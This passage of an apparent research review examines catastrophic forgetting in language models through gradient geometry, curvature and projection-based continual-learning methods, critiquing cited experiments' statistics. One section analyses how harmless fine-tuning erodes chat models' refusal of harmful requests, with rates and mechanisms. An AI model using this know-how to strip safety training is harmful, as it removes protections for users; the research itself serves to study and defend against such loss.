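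Finally, they retrained the model from the end of the sequence on mathematics alone. Its mathematics score rose from 57.66 to 66.04 in 135 steps, while creative writing fell by 0.56 points and the other two abilities improved slightly. Retraining on all four domains for 150 steps raised its mathematics score only to 63.54. Relearning from mathematics alone was only about 1.6 times as fast per step as the original mathematics stage, which had gained 6.9 points in 180 steps.

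### When a cosine is close to zero

The cosine between two random directions among n weights is typically about 1/√n in size. For four billion weights, this chance level is 0.000016. A cosine of 0.001 would look like zero on most graphs, but it is 63 times the chance level. The chance level is higher if the gradients are concentrated in fewer weights. For example, if both gradients lay almost entirely in the same million weights, a cosine of 0.001 would be typical of chance.

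A cosine can also be much larger in magnitude than expected by chance and still have little effect. Suppose two gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.001. A small plain gradient step that lowers the new loss by 1 unit then raises the old loss by 0.001 units. Comparing the cosine with chance shows whether the tasks are related, but predicting the damage also requires the gradients' lengths.

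Sampling noise can make related gradients look unrelated. The noise in two separate batches is nearly orthogonal, so it lengthens both measured gradients but adds little to their dot product. If noise makes up 90% of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.05, and at 99% it appears as about −0.005.

Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing two batches from the same task. In the 90% case, their cosine would be about 0.1 instead of 1. Dividing the measured −0.05 by 0.1 recovers the true value of −0.5. Ding and colleagues report no such correction, so their near-zero cosine could partly reflect noise. Noise is a particular concern in reinforcement learning, where the gradient depends on which answers the model happens to sample.

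### When the optimizer doesn't follow the gradient

Weight decay or the optimizer may cause an update not to follow the new task's gradient. Suppose the old task's gradient is (1, −2) and the new task's is (3, 1). Their dot product is 1, so a small plain gradient step for the new task should also help the old one. A step of (−0.3, −0.1) lowers the old loss by about 0.1. But an optimizer that moves both weights equally might take a step of (−0.1, −0.1), which raises the old loss by about 0.1.

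Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, behaves somewhat like this because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. *FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that Muon, a newer optimizer, equalises the singular values of a whole matrix. If the new gradient is a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, and momentum is ignored, Muon's step has 1 and 1 on the diagonal. An old gradient with 1 and −2 on its diagonal would give the same reversal as before.

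*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) measured how far different optimizers moved a small text classifier per unit of gradient. Plain gradient descent had an effective learning rate of 0.01 in every direction. Adam without momentum averaged 0.033 in the directions of highest curvature and 0.467 in the rest. With this version of Adam, comparing raw gradients could therefore understate the effect of conflict in the flatter directions, relative to the sharpest ones, by a factor of about 14.

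Ding and colleagues also used an adaptive optimizer, whose steps can point in a different direction from the gradient. A better test would take the dot product of the old task's gradient and the optimizer's next step, which a developer can calculate before applying it. This removes the mismatch for that one step but still omits curvature and later changes in the gradients.

### The choice of rank, batch and layer

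Subspace measures raise similar problems. A 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains, on average, 1/64 (about 1.6%) of a random vector's squared length. If a study finds 5% of an update's squared length there, that is about three times the chance level, even though 5% sounds small.

The subspace may also depend on the sample. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) split one batch of text in half and computed the 128 strongest gradient directions separately for each half, in four layers of a language model with 160 million weights. On average, only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. The two halves' subspaces, taken at the same moment in training, differed almost as much as subspaces taken a full update interval apart.

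Overlap between tasks therefore needs a same-task comparison as well as a random one. The distance Thomas reports implies a mean cosine of about 0.47 for the principal angles between the two halves. Two different tasks with the same mean cosine would look only half aligned, even though they overlapped as much as two samples from one task.

Rank affects the result in the same way. Suppose each of two tasks has 128 directions in a 768-dimensional space. The tasks share 39 strong directions, and each task's other 89 are random. Their average squared cosine is 1 for the shared directions alone but only about 0.39 for all 128. A researcher could report complete overlap at rank 39 and modest overlap at rank 128 for the same tasks.

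The list had no natural cutoff, because each direction near the 128th was only about 0.5% stronger than the next. More data didn't reveal one. Averaging 64 gradients would shrink pure noise eightfold, but the weaker directions shrank only about 2.5- to 4-fold, so they contained signal too. The number of reproducible directions also varied by layer, from 31 to 48, and fell from about 50 in a model with 70 million weights to about 21 in one with 6.9 billion.

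Choosing only the strongest directions may not be safe either. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) separated signal from noise in the gradients of a model with 124 million weights. The largest noise directions were often stronger than the signal and nearly orthogonal to its main directions. A top-ranked direction from one small batch may therefore contain little information about the task. Results from one kind of layer may also not apply to another, since Wang and colleagues found gradient conflict and geometry conflict in different module families.

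### Whether the dominant directions do the learning

Using a few top directions to represent a task also assumes that those directions matter for learning it. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies mostly within the few directions where the loss curves most sharply. They suggested that learning might happen mostly within this subspace.

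Song and colleagues tested this by training small image and text classifiers until more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in these dominant directions, one for each class, and then restricting the updates. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update in the dominant directions, but fell about as well as in ordinary training when they kept only the rest, called the bulk.

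Their explanation is that small-batch noise keeps pushing the weights up the steep sides of a valley, while progress comes from moving along its nearly flat floor. In their example, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²). At (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x. Yet removing all the error in y would lower the loss by 0.125, compared with only 0.05 for x. When they switched to using the full dataset at every step, the gradient's alignment with the sharp directions quickly vanished, and it returned when they switched back to small batches.

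Later experiments mostly support this finding. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, got the same result when several copies of a network trained separately and periodically averaged their weights. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also found that training stalled when restricted to the dominant directions, but some runs restricted to the bulk diverged. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) scaled the dominant and bulk parts of each update separately. Larger steps in the dominant directions made training less stable, while larger steps in the bulk made it faster. Their method roughly halved the training needed for two small language models.

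The new task's strongest gradient directions may therefore be poor predictors of what training on it will change. The old task's sharp directions still matter for forgetting. These experiments didn't include an earlier task, so they don't show whether learning in the bulk would protect one.

The division between dominant and bulk directions also depends on how they are defined. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) divided the singular directions of language-model gradients instead of those of the Hessian. About 94–97% of the directions were weak, but they contributed only 15–26% of the equalised update's alignment with a reference gradient. With momentum included, their share of the alignment on one mathematics dataset was 25%, 10% and 64% at successive checkpoints.

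*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in another sense, to mean directions in which a small change to the initial weights passes through training almost unchanged. Training restricted to these directions made no progress, the opposite of what Song and colleagues found for their bulk.

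## Loss of refusal behaviour after harmless fine-tuning

Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly after the models have learned language and general knowledge. Later fine-tuning on harmless text can undo much of this training. Refusal is a useful test of the geometric measures because refusal rates can drop sharply within a few training steps, while general benchmark scores fall much less.

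Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of two chat models on harmless general instructions. They measured forgetting as the rise in the percentage of harmful test requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model. They also tested versions of the models that had extra training on about 10,000 refusals before this fine-tuning.

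| Model | Unsafe answers: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 | MMLU: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2, 75.4, 71.2 | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra refusals | 0, 59.6, 67.6 | 63.1, 47.2, 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3, 63.6, 57.9 | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra refusals | 0, 67.5, 57.6 | 73.7, 68.7, 48.5 |

Most of the loss of refusal happened in the first 100 examples, or 25 training steps. Over those steps Qwen lost about 5 points on MMLU, but Llama lost 14 to 16, so its general skills clearly suffered too. By 5,000 examples Llama's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. An unsafe-answer rate is hard to interpret when a model's general skills are that poor, which supports the argument in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that safety scores should be read alongside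 capability.

LoRA slowed the loss of refusal behaviour. Standard Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of requests after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial loss of refusal after LoRA training on school arithmetic, though less than after training on harmful data.

The contrast between refusal and general knowledge may partly come from how they are scored. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on its first few words. Guo and colleagues decoded each layer's internal state at the first word of the answer. After fine-tuning, the logits of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose higher. A modest change in logits can therefore turn a refusal into an unsafe answer.

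### How curvature could bend training towards refusal

If refusal depends on only a few directions in weight space, a random update should mostly miss them. A theory published in February 2026 explains how training could still damage refusal, even if its first step avoids those directions. It depends on an "alignment instability condition" with three parts:

- The Fisher matrix for refusal is large in only a few directions.
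- The new task's initial gradient is nearly orthogonal to those directions.
- The new task's curvature turns later steps towards them.

Let b be the new task's gradient at the start and H_B its Hessian. If training follows the gradient in very small steps for a time t, the weights move by about

−tb + ½t²H_B b

The first term describes a straight path for the weights, and the second bends that path because the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term differs from the main part of Kwapong's predictor, which uses the old task's curvature.

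The theory then considers only the part of this movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix F. Let ε limit the size of b's contribution to this part, and let γ be the smallest possible size of H_B b's contribution. For short times, leaving out an error of order t³, the weighted movement is at least

(γ/2)t² − εt

The two terms have opposite signs because the bend might first have to cancel a small initial movement in the other direction. The bound is zero or negative until t = 2ε/γ, and since a length can't be negative, it is consistent with no damage up to that point. If γ is 2 and ε is 0.1, the bound is informative only after t = 0.1.

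Damage is about half the square of the weighted movement. If ε is zero, squaring (γ/2)t² and halving the result gives a bound of γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16.

An example with two weights shows how the training path can bend. Suppose the loss on refusals is 50x² and the new task's loss is xy − y. At (0, 0), the new task's gradient is (0, −1), so training first moves the weights along y, which doesn't change the refusal loss. But as y grows, the new task's loss begins to slope along x, so x changes too. After training time t, the weights are close to (−t²/2, t) and the refusal loss is about 12.5t⁴, which is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2.

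### What the theorem assumes

The main proof assumes that the aligned model gives exactly the ideal probabilities for refusals, so the old gradient is zero. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about how the damage grows near the starting weights.

In Kwapong's image classifiers, the stored curvature-based predictor tracked slow forgetting better near an optimum. Its correlation with slow forgetting was −0.12 in the network that reached only 78% accuracy. With frozen pretrained features, the remaining gradient on the old task was small and the correlation rose to 0.76. A model that refuses every test request may still have a sizeable gradient on refusals, because the loss also depends on how confident the model is and how it words its refusals.

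The last step of the proof has a more serious gap. The error in the damage formula can grow with the cube of the distance moved, and therefore with t³. For small t, an error of that size is larger than the predicted damage, which grows with t⁴, and could cancel it.

Changing the refusal loss in the two-weight example to 50(x + y²/2)² shows this. The new task, the path, and the refusal loss's starting gradient and curvature all stay the same. But x + y²/2 stays close to zero along the path, so the loss at t = 0.2 is about 0.000002 instead of 0.02. The sensitive direction has turned as the weights moved. The appendix excludes this example by requiring the drift to outpace the turning, but it leaves the cubic error in place. The theory therefore describes a way refusal could fail but doesn't establish its conclusion that failure is inevitable.

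The researchers also didn't measure the fourth-power growth, because they tested refusal only after training. The results from Guo and colleagues can't show this growth either, because unsafe answers were already close to their highest level after 25 steps. The researchers also didn't measure the initial overlap, and they describe the calculation needed for the coupling strength as computationally prohibitive.

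The closest step-by-step evidence doesn't fit a path that starts out nearly orthogonal. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) tracked changes in a model's internal activity along a direction associated with its earlier training. The cosine between the change and this direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. If the movement came only from the bend, the cosine would start near zero and at first grow in proportion to time. Blocking movement along the direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, so the direction mattered for safety. However, the study measured activity rather than weights, and its direction may not match the sensitive directions in the theory.

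### Testing a Fisher-weighted overlap score

The same researchers tested one part of the theory, that refusal depends on few directions. They calculated gradients for 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated the resulting Fisher matrix. Because 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions, however many weights the model has, only the rapid drop in strength within those 100 is informative.

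They then used the Fisher matrix to score the weight change d from each fine-tuning run:

overlap score = dᵀFd

This is twice the usual estimate of damage, ½dᵀFd. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, describes that estimate as exact only under the second-order approximation.

The test used seven datasets and two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Three datasets were harmless: dialogue summaries, general instructions and school arithmetic. Two contained bad financial or medical advice, and one contained openly harmful answers. The seventh contained 100 ordinary instructions that an earlier study had flagged as damaging to refusal. Another language model rated each fine-tuned model's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

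After full fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets, ratings ranged from 2.15 to 3.42 for Qwen and from 1.38 to 1.77 for Llama. After fine-tuning on the other four, they ranged from 3.68 to 3.98 for Qwen and from 3.65 to 4.51 for Llama. The overlap score broadly separated the same two groups, except that it didn't clearly distinguish the flagged instructions from the harmless datasets.

This exception matters because the flagged instructions were the only damaging dataset that looked harmless. A developer could recognise bad medical advice by reading it, so the score failed where a geometric warning would have been most useful. The researchers suggest that noise or the variety of the instructions may have hidden the overlap.

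Some of the score's success may also come from update size, since the researchers report no comparison with the update norm. They compressed each weight matrix's gradients and updates to 4,096 numbers by random projection, which adds a typical error of about 0.016 to a cosine between a gradient and an update. If the true cosines were much smaller than that, the score would mostly reflect the lengths of the gradients and the update. Dividing the score by that of a random update of the same length, as *MixSD* did for its Fisher measure, would test the effect of direction more fairly.

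Under LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA's intruder dimensions make the original Fisher matrix less reliable. LoRA's effects were also less uniform. Fine-tuning Llama on two harmless datasets left its harmfulness rating at 1.10, almost the same as the original 1.11, which contradicts the researchers' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

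The score can only be computed after the model has trained on the new dataset, because the formula needs d, which doesn't exist until then. The researchers nevertheless present it as a way to assess risk in advance, using only that dataset and a saved Fisher matrix. Scoring a short trial run might give an earlier warning, but they didn't test this.

### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

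A large overlap between an update and the directions that matter for refusal would be a more specific warning of lost refusal if those directions mattered little for other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They took the main directions of the weight changes from general alignment training and from training on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or harmful answers and measured how much of each new update lay in these directions.

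Harmful and mathematics updates had similar shares of their squared length in the main directions, and both shares were close to the share in randomly chosen directions. But the main directions had more effect on behaviour than random ones. Keeping only the part of a mathematics update in the main directions improved mathematics performance more than keeping an equally large random part. Likewise, keeping only that part of a harmful update increased harmfulness more than keeping an equally large random part.

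Comparing the updates' own main directions gave a similar result. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most in the generally aligned models, while the mathematical and safety updates overlapped most in the safety-trained models. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance.

These results are evidence against treating the main directions of alignment training as a separate safety subspace. They don't refute the claim that refusal is sensitive to only a few directions. Ponkshe and colleagues identified directions by how far alignment training moved the weights, while the Fisher matrix identifies them by how strongly a small movement changes the outputs, so the two sets could differ. But if the sensitive directions also affect many other abilities, a high overlap score may only mean that an update changes the model a lot.

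### Gradient conflict can contribute without being necessary

An older explanation is gradient conflict, here meaning that some harmless examples change the weights in a direction that weakens refusal. Guo and colleagues tested it with two published methods of ranking examples by conflict. They fine-tuned Llama on the 100 lowest-ranked examples and on 100 random ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

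| Llama version | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| 256 extra refusals | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Even low-conflict examples weakened refusal severely, so strong conflict doesn't seem necessary for refusal to be lost. But low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points, which suggests that conflict affects how much refusal is lost. Guo and colleagues nevertheless state that high-conflict, low-conflict and random examples all had comparable effects, but they give no figures for the high-conflict ones.

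"Low conflict" is also relative, so the lowest-ranked examples in a dataset could still conflict somewhat with refusal, and the researchers don't report the cosines. Conflict can appear after training starts, as it does in the two-weight example once the path bends. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on an initial ranking, but weaker evidence that conflict plays no part during training.

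The flagged instructions in the overlap test partly support the gradient account, because the earlier study identified them using gradients. Full fine-tuning on them gave Llama a harmfulness rating of 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random instructions from the same collection. For Qwen, the ratings were 3.68 and 2.92. Conflict may therefore be enough to cause severe damage in some settings, but it isn't enough in all of them. With LoRA, Llama's rating was 1.18 after training on the flagged instructions, slightly below the 1.31 for random ones.

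*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* separated conflict from curvature more directly, by measuring the conflict and curvature terms of the loss expansion at each step. It used a model with 70 million weights, which was fine-tuned on a narrow set of text and then trained again on its pretraining data. The more concentrated the fine-tuning data, the more the curvature term mattered when the model lost what it had learned from that data. This supports the idea that curvature can erase fine-tuned behaviour without gradient conflict, although the model was much smaller than the chat models in the refusal studies.

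### Do aligned models start out sharp or flat?

Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training made the model flatter, whereas the alignment instability theory places refusal in a few directions of sharp curvature from the start. They defined sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for one block of weights, computed on harmful requests paired with refusals. In most layers, this value was about 100 times lower after the extra training. If that drop reflected the true curvature, an update would have to be ten times as long to cause the same damage.

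They propose that harmless fine-tuning increases sharpness again near the model's output. After 100 examples, sharpness in one of the final layer's weight matrices was 11.2 times as high for refusals, but only 1.2 times as high for SciQ, a set of science questions. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals fell further.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a Fisher matrix can be both concentrated and small. The first study examined how strongly curvature was concentrated in a few directions, while the second also compared its absolute level before and after extra refusal training. Guo and colleagues also found strong concentration in the model without extra training. For refusals, one direction per block held an average of 49% of the total over the 64 strongest directions, compared with 27% for SciQ. This may be partly because refusals tend to use similar wording.

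The way Guo and colleagues estimated sharpness could also explain much of the flattening and later rise. They used gradients for fixed refusal texts rather than for answers sampled from the model. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient of log p with respect to the difference in logits is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this value 100 times smaller, and then lowering p to 0.967 makes it about 11 times larger. Averaging the squared gradient over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives p(1 − p), which rises only about threefold for the same drop in p.

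The refusal texts also came from the extra training data. The further-trained model had already learned to produce them, so small gradients were to be expected. Fine-tuning that makes those refusals less likely would enlarge the gradients again, even if the rise in sharpness did not contribute to the loss of refusals. SciQ had less room for a proportional rise, because the model already got about 9% of those questions wrong and so probably had some large gradients to begin with.

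As a second kind of evidence that the final layer is responsible, Guo and colleagues copied that layer's internal state at the first word of the answer from the model that still refused into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance logits. Only a normalisation step and the output weights come after this state, so copying it should restore nearly all of the difference wherever the damage began. The result fits their finding that a few safety examples can restore refusal, but it doesn't identify the final layer as the source of the loss.

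Sharpness-aware training, which favours flatter regions of the loss, gives more direct evidence that curvature plays a role. With the same 100 harmless examples, it reduced unsafe answers from 75.4% to 63.3% for standard Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% for standard Qwen. It also preserved more of both models' MMLU scores, so it may have protected refusal by limiting change in general. Guo and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved, so the benefit could come from lower curvature, a smaller update or both.

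## Whether enforcing orthogonal or non-conflicting updates reduces forgetting

To test whether changing the geometry of training reduces forgetting, researchers train one model as usual and another with a single geometric property changed, then compare how much each forgets. Unlike a correlation, this intervention can show whether the change itself reduces forgetting. If gradient conflict causes forgetting, removing the conflict should reduce forgetting. The comparison is fair only if both models learn the new task equally well, because any method can prevent forgetting by stopping the model from learning the new task.

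### What a projection step does

Most of these interventions use projection, which removes the part of the new task's gradient that lies along a protected direction. If a is the old task's gradient and b is the new task's, the projected gradient is

b′ = b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a

In the report's first two-weight example, the old loss is ½(10x² + y²), the weights are (0.3, 4), a is (3, 4) and b is (0, −2). The formula gives b′ = (0.96, −0.72), which has a dot product of zero with a and a length of 1.2, compared with 2 for b. The table compares steps of 0.1 times each gradient with a shorter step along b. Progress is the decrease in the new loss that the new gradient predicts.

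| Step | Progress on new task | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Projected gradient | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Original gradient, shortened to equal progress | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Projection cuts the damage from 0.82 to 0.05. About two thirds of that improvement comes from learning less, and a shorter step in the original direction would also have cut the damage to 0.29. Only the further drop from 0.29 to 0.05 is due to the change of direction. The remaining 0.05 is the curvature term, which this kind of projection doesn't remove.

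### What the early methods protect

Gradient episodic memory changes a step only when it conflicts with stored examples, so it still allows updates that help old tasks. Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradient directions from earlier tasks instead of examples. It removes the new gradient's component along each stored direction, whether that component would harm the old task or help it. The stored directions were also computed at earlier weights, so they can become inaccurate as the weights change. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the number of stored directions grows with the number of tasks, which makes storage and projection impractical for large models.

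Gradient projection memory keeps updates orthogonal to the main directions of each layer's inputs on old tasks. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and all old inputs lie along the first axis, changing only the second column of W, by any amount, doesn't affect the layer's output on those inputs. This avoids the curvature problem as long as the stored directions cover the old inputs. But each new task leaves fewer directions for later updates. If each task takes up 50 directions in a layer with 768 inputs, only 18 remain after 15 tasks.

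*Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested later variants of these methods rather than the originals. O-LoRA gives each task its own LoRA adapter and pushes new adapters to be orthogonal to earlier ones. N-LoRA makes adapters sparse so that they collide less. The paper's own method, GORP, resembles gradient projection memory but builds its protected subspace from running averages of gradients. The table shows the average final accuracy of T5-Large, a language model with 770 million weights.

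| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter per task, no constraint | 66.4 | 56.7 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| N-LoRA | 78.8 | 72.4 |
| GORP | 79.8 | 76.0 |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

O-LoRA's gains of 9 and 13 points over unconstrained adapters suggest that orthogonality may help. But N-LoRA did better without requiring orthogonality, and its sparsity penalty usually shrinks updates too, so smaller updates may explain part of its gain. GORP also trains full-rank weights alongside its adapters, so projection alone may not explain its lead. On LLaMA2-7B the differences were smaller, with averages of 76.1 for O-LoRA, 77.6 for N-LoRA and 78.6 for GORP.

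### An orthogonality test that barely changed the angle

Steele compared O-LoRA with ordinary LoRA on Split-CIFAR100, using an image model, rank-8 adapters and five random seeds. Forgetting was 12.9 percentage points with O-LoRA and 13.5 with ordinary LoRA, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.73). The mean angle between task subspaces was 1.06 radians with O-LoRA and 1.05 with ordinary LoRA, both about 60 degrees. Steele concludes that the tasks were already orthogonal enough that O-LoRA could add little.

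The results don't support that explanation well. At 60 degrees, the closest pair of directions still has a cosine of 0.5, which is far from orthogonal. There was also plenty of forgetting left to prevent, since the EWC penalty reduced it to 9.0 points in the same setting. EWC doesn't seem to have done this by reducing learning, because final accuracy and forgetting add up to about 99% both with and without it. But forgetting was only 8.6 points with ordinary LoRA at rank 4, so a smaller adapter protected old tasks about as well as EWC.

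The experiment doesn't show that orthogonality is unimportant either, because the measured angle changed by less than one degree. Steele calculated this angle from the tasks' gradients, whereas O-LoRA constrains the adapters. The penalty may have made the adapters orthogonal without changing the gradient angle, or it may have been too weak to have much effect. Measuring the angle between the adapters would distinguish these possibilities.

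The test was also imprecise. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, the 95% interval for O-LoRA's effect runs from about 4.5 points less forgetting to 3.3 points more, which includes a benefit as large as EWC's.

Steele also reports zero forgetting when each task has a separate adapter, and attributes this to perfect orthogonality. But switching adapters would prevent forgetting even if every adapter changed the weights in the same direction, because only one is active at a time.

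### Removing conflict before training starts

*Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (Pasquali, Barros and colleagues, 2026) presents Slice, a method that sets the adapter's starting values once per task. Slice calculates gradients on small samples of new and old data. If they conflict, it projects the new gradient. It then uses the main directions of the result as the starting values. Training after that is unconstrained, so the adapter can still follow conflicting gradients later.

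Pasquali and colleagues tested Slice on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also built three task sequences that should conflict strongly, by searching all 1,370,754 sets of five tasks from a pool of 46 for the lowest average gradient cosines. The most useful comparison is with LoRA-GA, which also initialises adapters from the new task's gradient, but without projection. LoRAM uses fixed directions that don't depend on the data. The table gives forgetting in points for rank-64 adapters, with full projection for Slice. Negative values mean old tasks improved.

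| Sequence | Ordinary LoRA | LoRAM | LoRA-GA | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation 1 | −0.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Text generation 2 | 9.8 | 15.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| TRACE, six varied tasks | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Opposing gradients 1 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 | −4.0 |
| Opposing gradients 2 | 1.4 | −6.7 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Opposing gradients 3 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

Slice forgot less than LoRAM on five of the six sequences, but less than LoRA-GA on only two. It also forgot more than LoRA-GA on two of the three sequences chosen for conflict, where projection should help most. Its largest advantage over LoRA-GA was on the first opposing sequence, but this reversed when the researchers repeated the test with rank-128 adapters.

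The amount of projection had no consistent effect on forgetting. On the third opposing sequence, removing 50%, 75% and 100% of the conflicting component changed forgetting by +6.1, −5.5 and +2.2 points relative to LoRA-GA. Much of this variation could be noise, because each score comes from at most 64 test examples. A score of 25% on 64 right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of about 5 points. The paper gives no error ranges.

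The study is better controlled than many. Pasquali and colleagues matched the starting size of the adapters for Slice, LoRA-GA and LoRAM, because earlier work had shown that size alone could explain the benefits of special starting values. Slice and LoRA-GA also scored similarly just after learning each task, with average differences of −1.7 to +4.2 points. The starting size wasn't matched for ordinary LoRA, so Slice's large gains over it are harder to interpret.

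Scale could still matter more than projection. On the third opposing sequence, halving the adapter's scaling factor reduced Slice's forgetting from 12.8 points to −0.9, and the model learned the new tasks slightly better. Halving it had no comparable effect on the other two sequences in this test.

### Protecting directions at every step

FOGO, an optimizer from Nguyen and colleagues, adjusts updates throughout training without needing old data. It starts with Muon's equalised step and compares it with a compact memory of earlier update directions. One filter reduces components that strongly oppose or repeat recent directions. After each task, FOGO saves important directions and keeps later updates nearly orthogonal to them.

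The table compares forgetting under Adam, Muon and FOGO. PACS contains seven object classes shown as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The CIFAR-10 runs added new classes in stages and replayed old examples. LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images, learned ten question types with adapters.

| Experiment | Adam | Muon | FOGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, average forgetting | 15.5 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
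| CIFAR-10, average forgetting | 52.2 | 65.9 | 50.3 |
| LLaVA-7B, total forgetting | 18.1 | 17.4 | 7.1 |

On PACS, Muon accounts for about 70% of FOGO's reduction in forgetting relative to Adam, although Muon stores no information about earlier tasks. Muon and FOGO had almost the same average accuracy, at 87.8% and 87.9%. If accuracy was measured after the final task, as is usual, FOGO must have been about 2 points less accurate than Muon on each new domain just after training on it, because it forgot less but ended at the same level. FOGO's remaining advantage in forgetting could therefore come partly from learning less.

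On PACS, removing the filter for recent conflicts raised forgetting only from 6.77 to 6.90 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the retention to the directions saved from earlier tasks. On CIFAR-10, training with Muon caused far more forgetting than training with Adam, so equalising updates doesn't reliably preserve performance on old tasks.

The LLaVA-7B result is stronger evidence that the saved directions help reduce forgetting. Compared with Muon, FOGO reduced total forgetting by about 10 points, or roughly 1 point per task, and raised average accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5%. This 1.6-point gain is larger than the reduction in forgetting would produce alone, so the model probably didn't forget less because it had learned less. But the paper gives no error range for this experiment.

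FOGO also rescales each matrix's step to a fixed length after removing protected components. This prevents projection from shrinking the steps, but the total distance moved from the starting weights still depends on the steps' directions. Ten steps of length 1 end at a distance of 10 from the start if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are orthogonal to each other.

### Using conflict to control a merge

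The merging method from Wang and colleagues trains a separate update for each task and then decides how to combine them. For each layer, it calculates an ordinary merge and a second merge that adjusts for the updates' covariances. It then mixes the two:

merged update = α × adjusted merge + (1 − α) × ordinary merge

The gate α rises with the average geometry conflict between the updates, so high conflict gives more weight to the adjusted merge rather than blocking an update.

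On the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, the method beat the best alternative that also needed no old data by 1.6 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.7 with the 8-billion and 1.2 with the 14-billion. After training on mathematics and code, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.3% across six benchmarks with the method and 56.8% with the best such alternative. The paper's text gives the first average as 62.6%, but the scores in its table average 58.3%.

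Judging by these scores, the full method works fairly well, but the gate seems to contribute little. On the 0.6-billion-weight model, overall accuracy was 27.1% with the full method and 26.7–26.8% when the researchers removed either the gate or the shared covariance metric. All versions merged the same task updates, which controls for new-task learning before the merge. But removing the gate also applied the adjusted merge at full strength everywhere. A constant α with the same average, or the same α values shuffled between layers, would better test whether conflict identifies the right layers.

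### Near-orthogonal gradients without a separate test

*TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) describes an addition to a language model that changes how updates from different kinds of text affect its weights. Ganguli trained models with this addition on up to six kinds of text in sequence, with one billion tokens of each, and reports that forgetting was low and that gradients from different kinds of text were at least 99.59% orthogonal.

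This percentage makes the gradients sound less related than they were. The figures match the sine of the angle between gradients, so a cosine of 0.5 would still count as 86.6% orthogonal, and 99.59% corresponds to a mean absolute cosine of 0.09. Random gradients spread evenly over the roughly 101 million trained weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. Ganguli doesn't report the percentage for ordinary fine-tuning, so it isn't clear that TFGN made gradients more orthogonal.

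Forgetting was much lower with TFGN. Ganguli measures it by backward transfer, the average relative change in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on earlier text, where negative values mean that perplexity rose. In a model based on GPT-2 Medium and trained from scratch, backward transfer was −0.083 with TFGN, a rise in perplexity of about 8%, compared with −1.170 for standard fine-tuning and −1.005 for LoRA.

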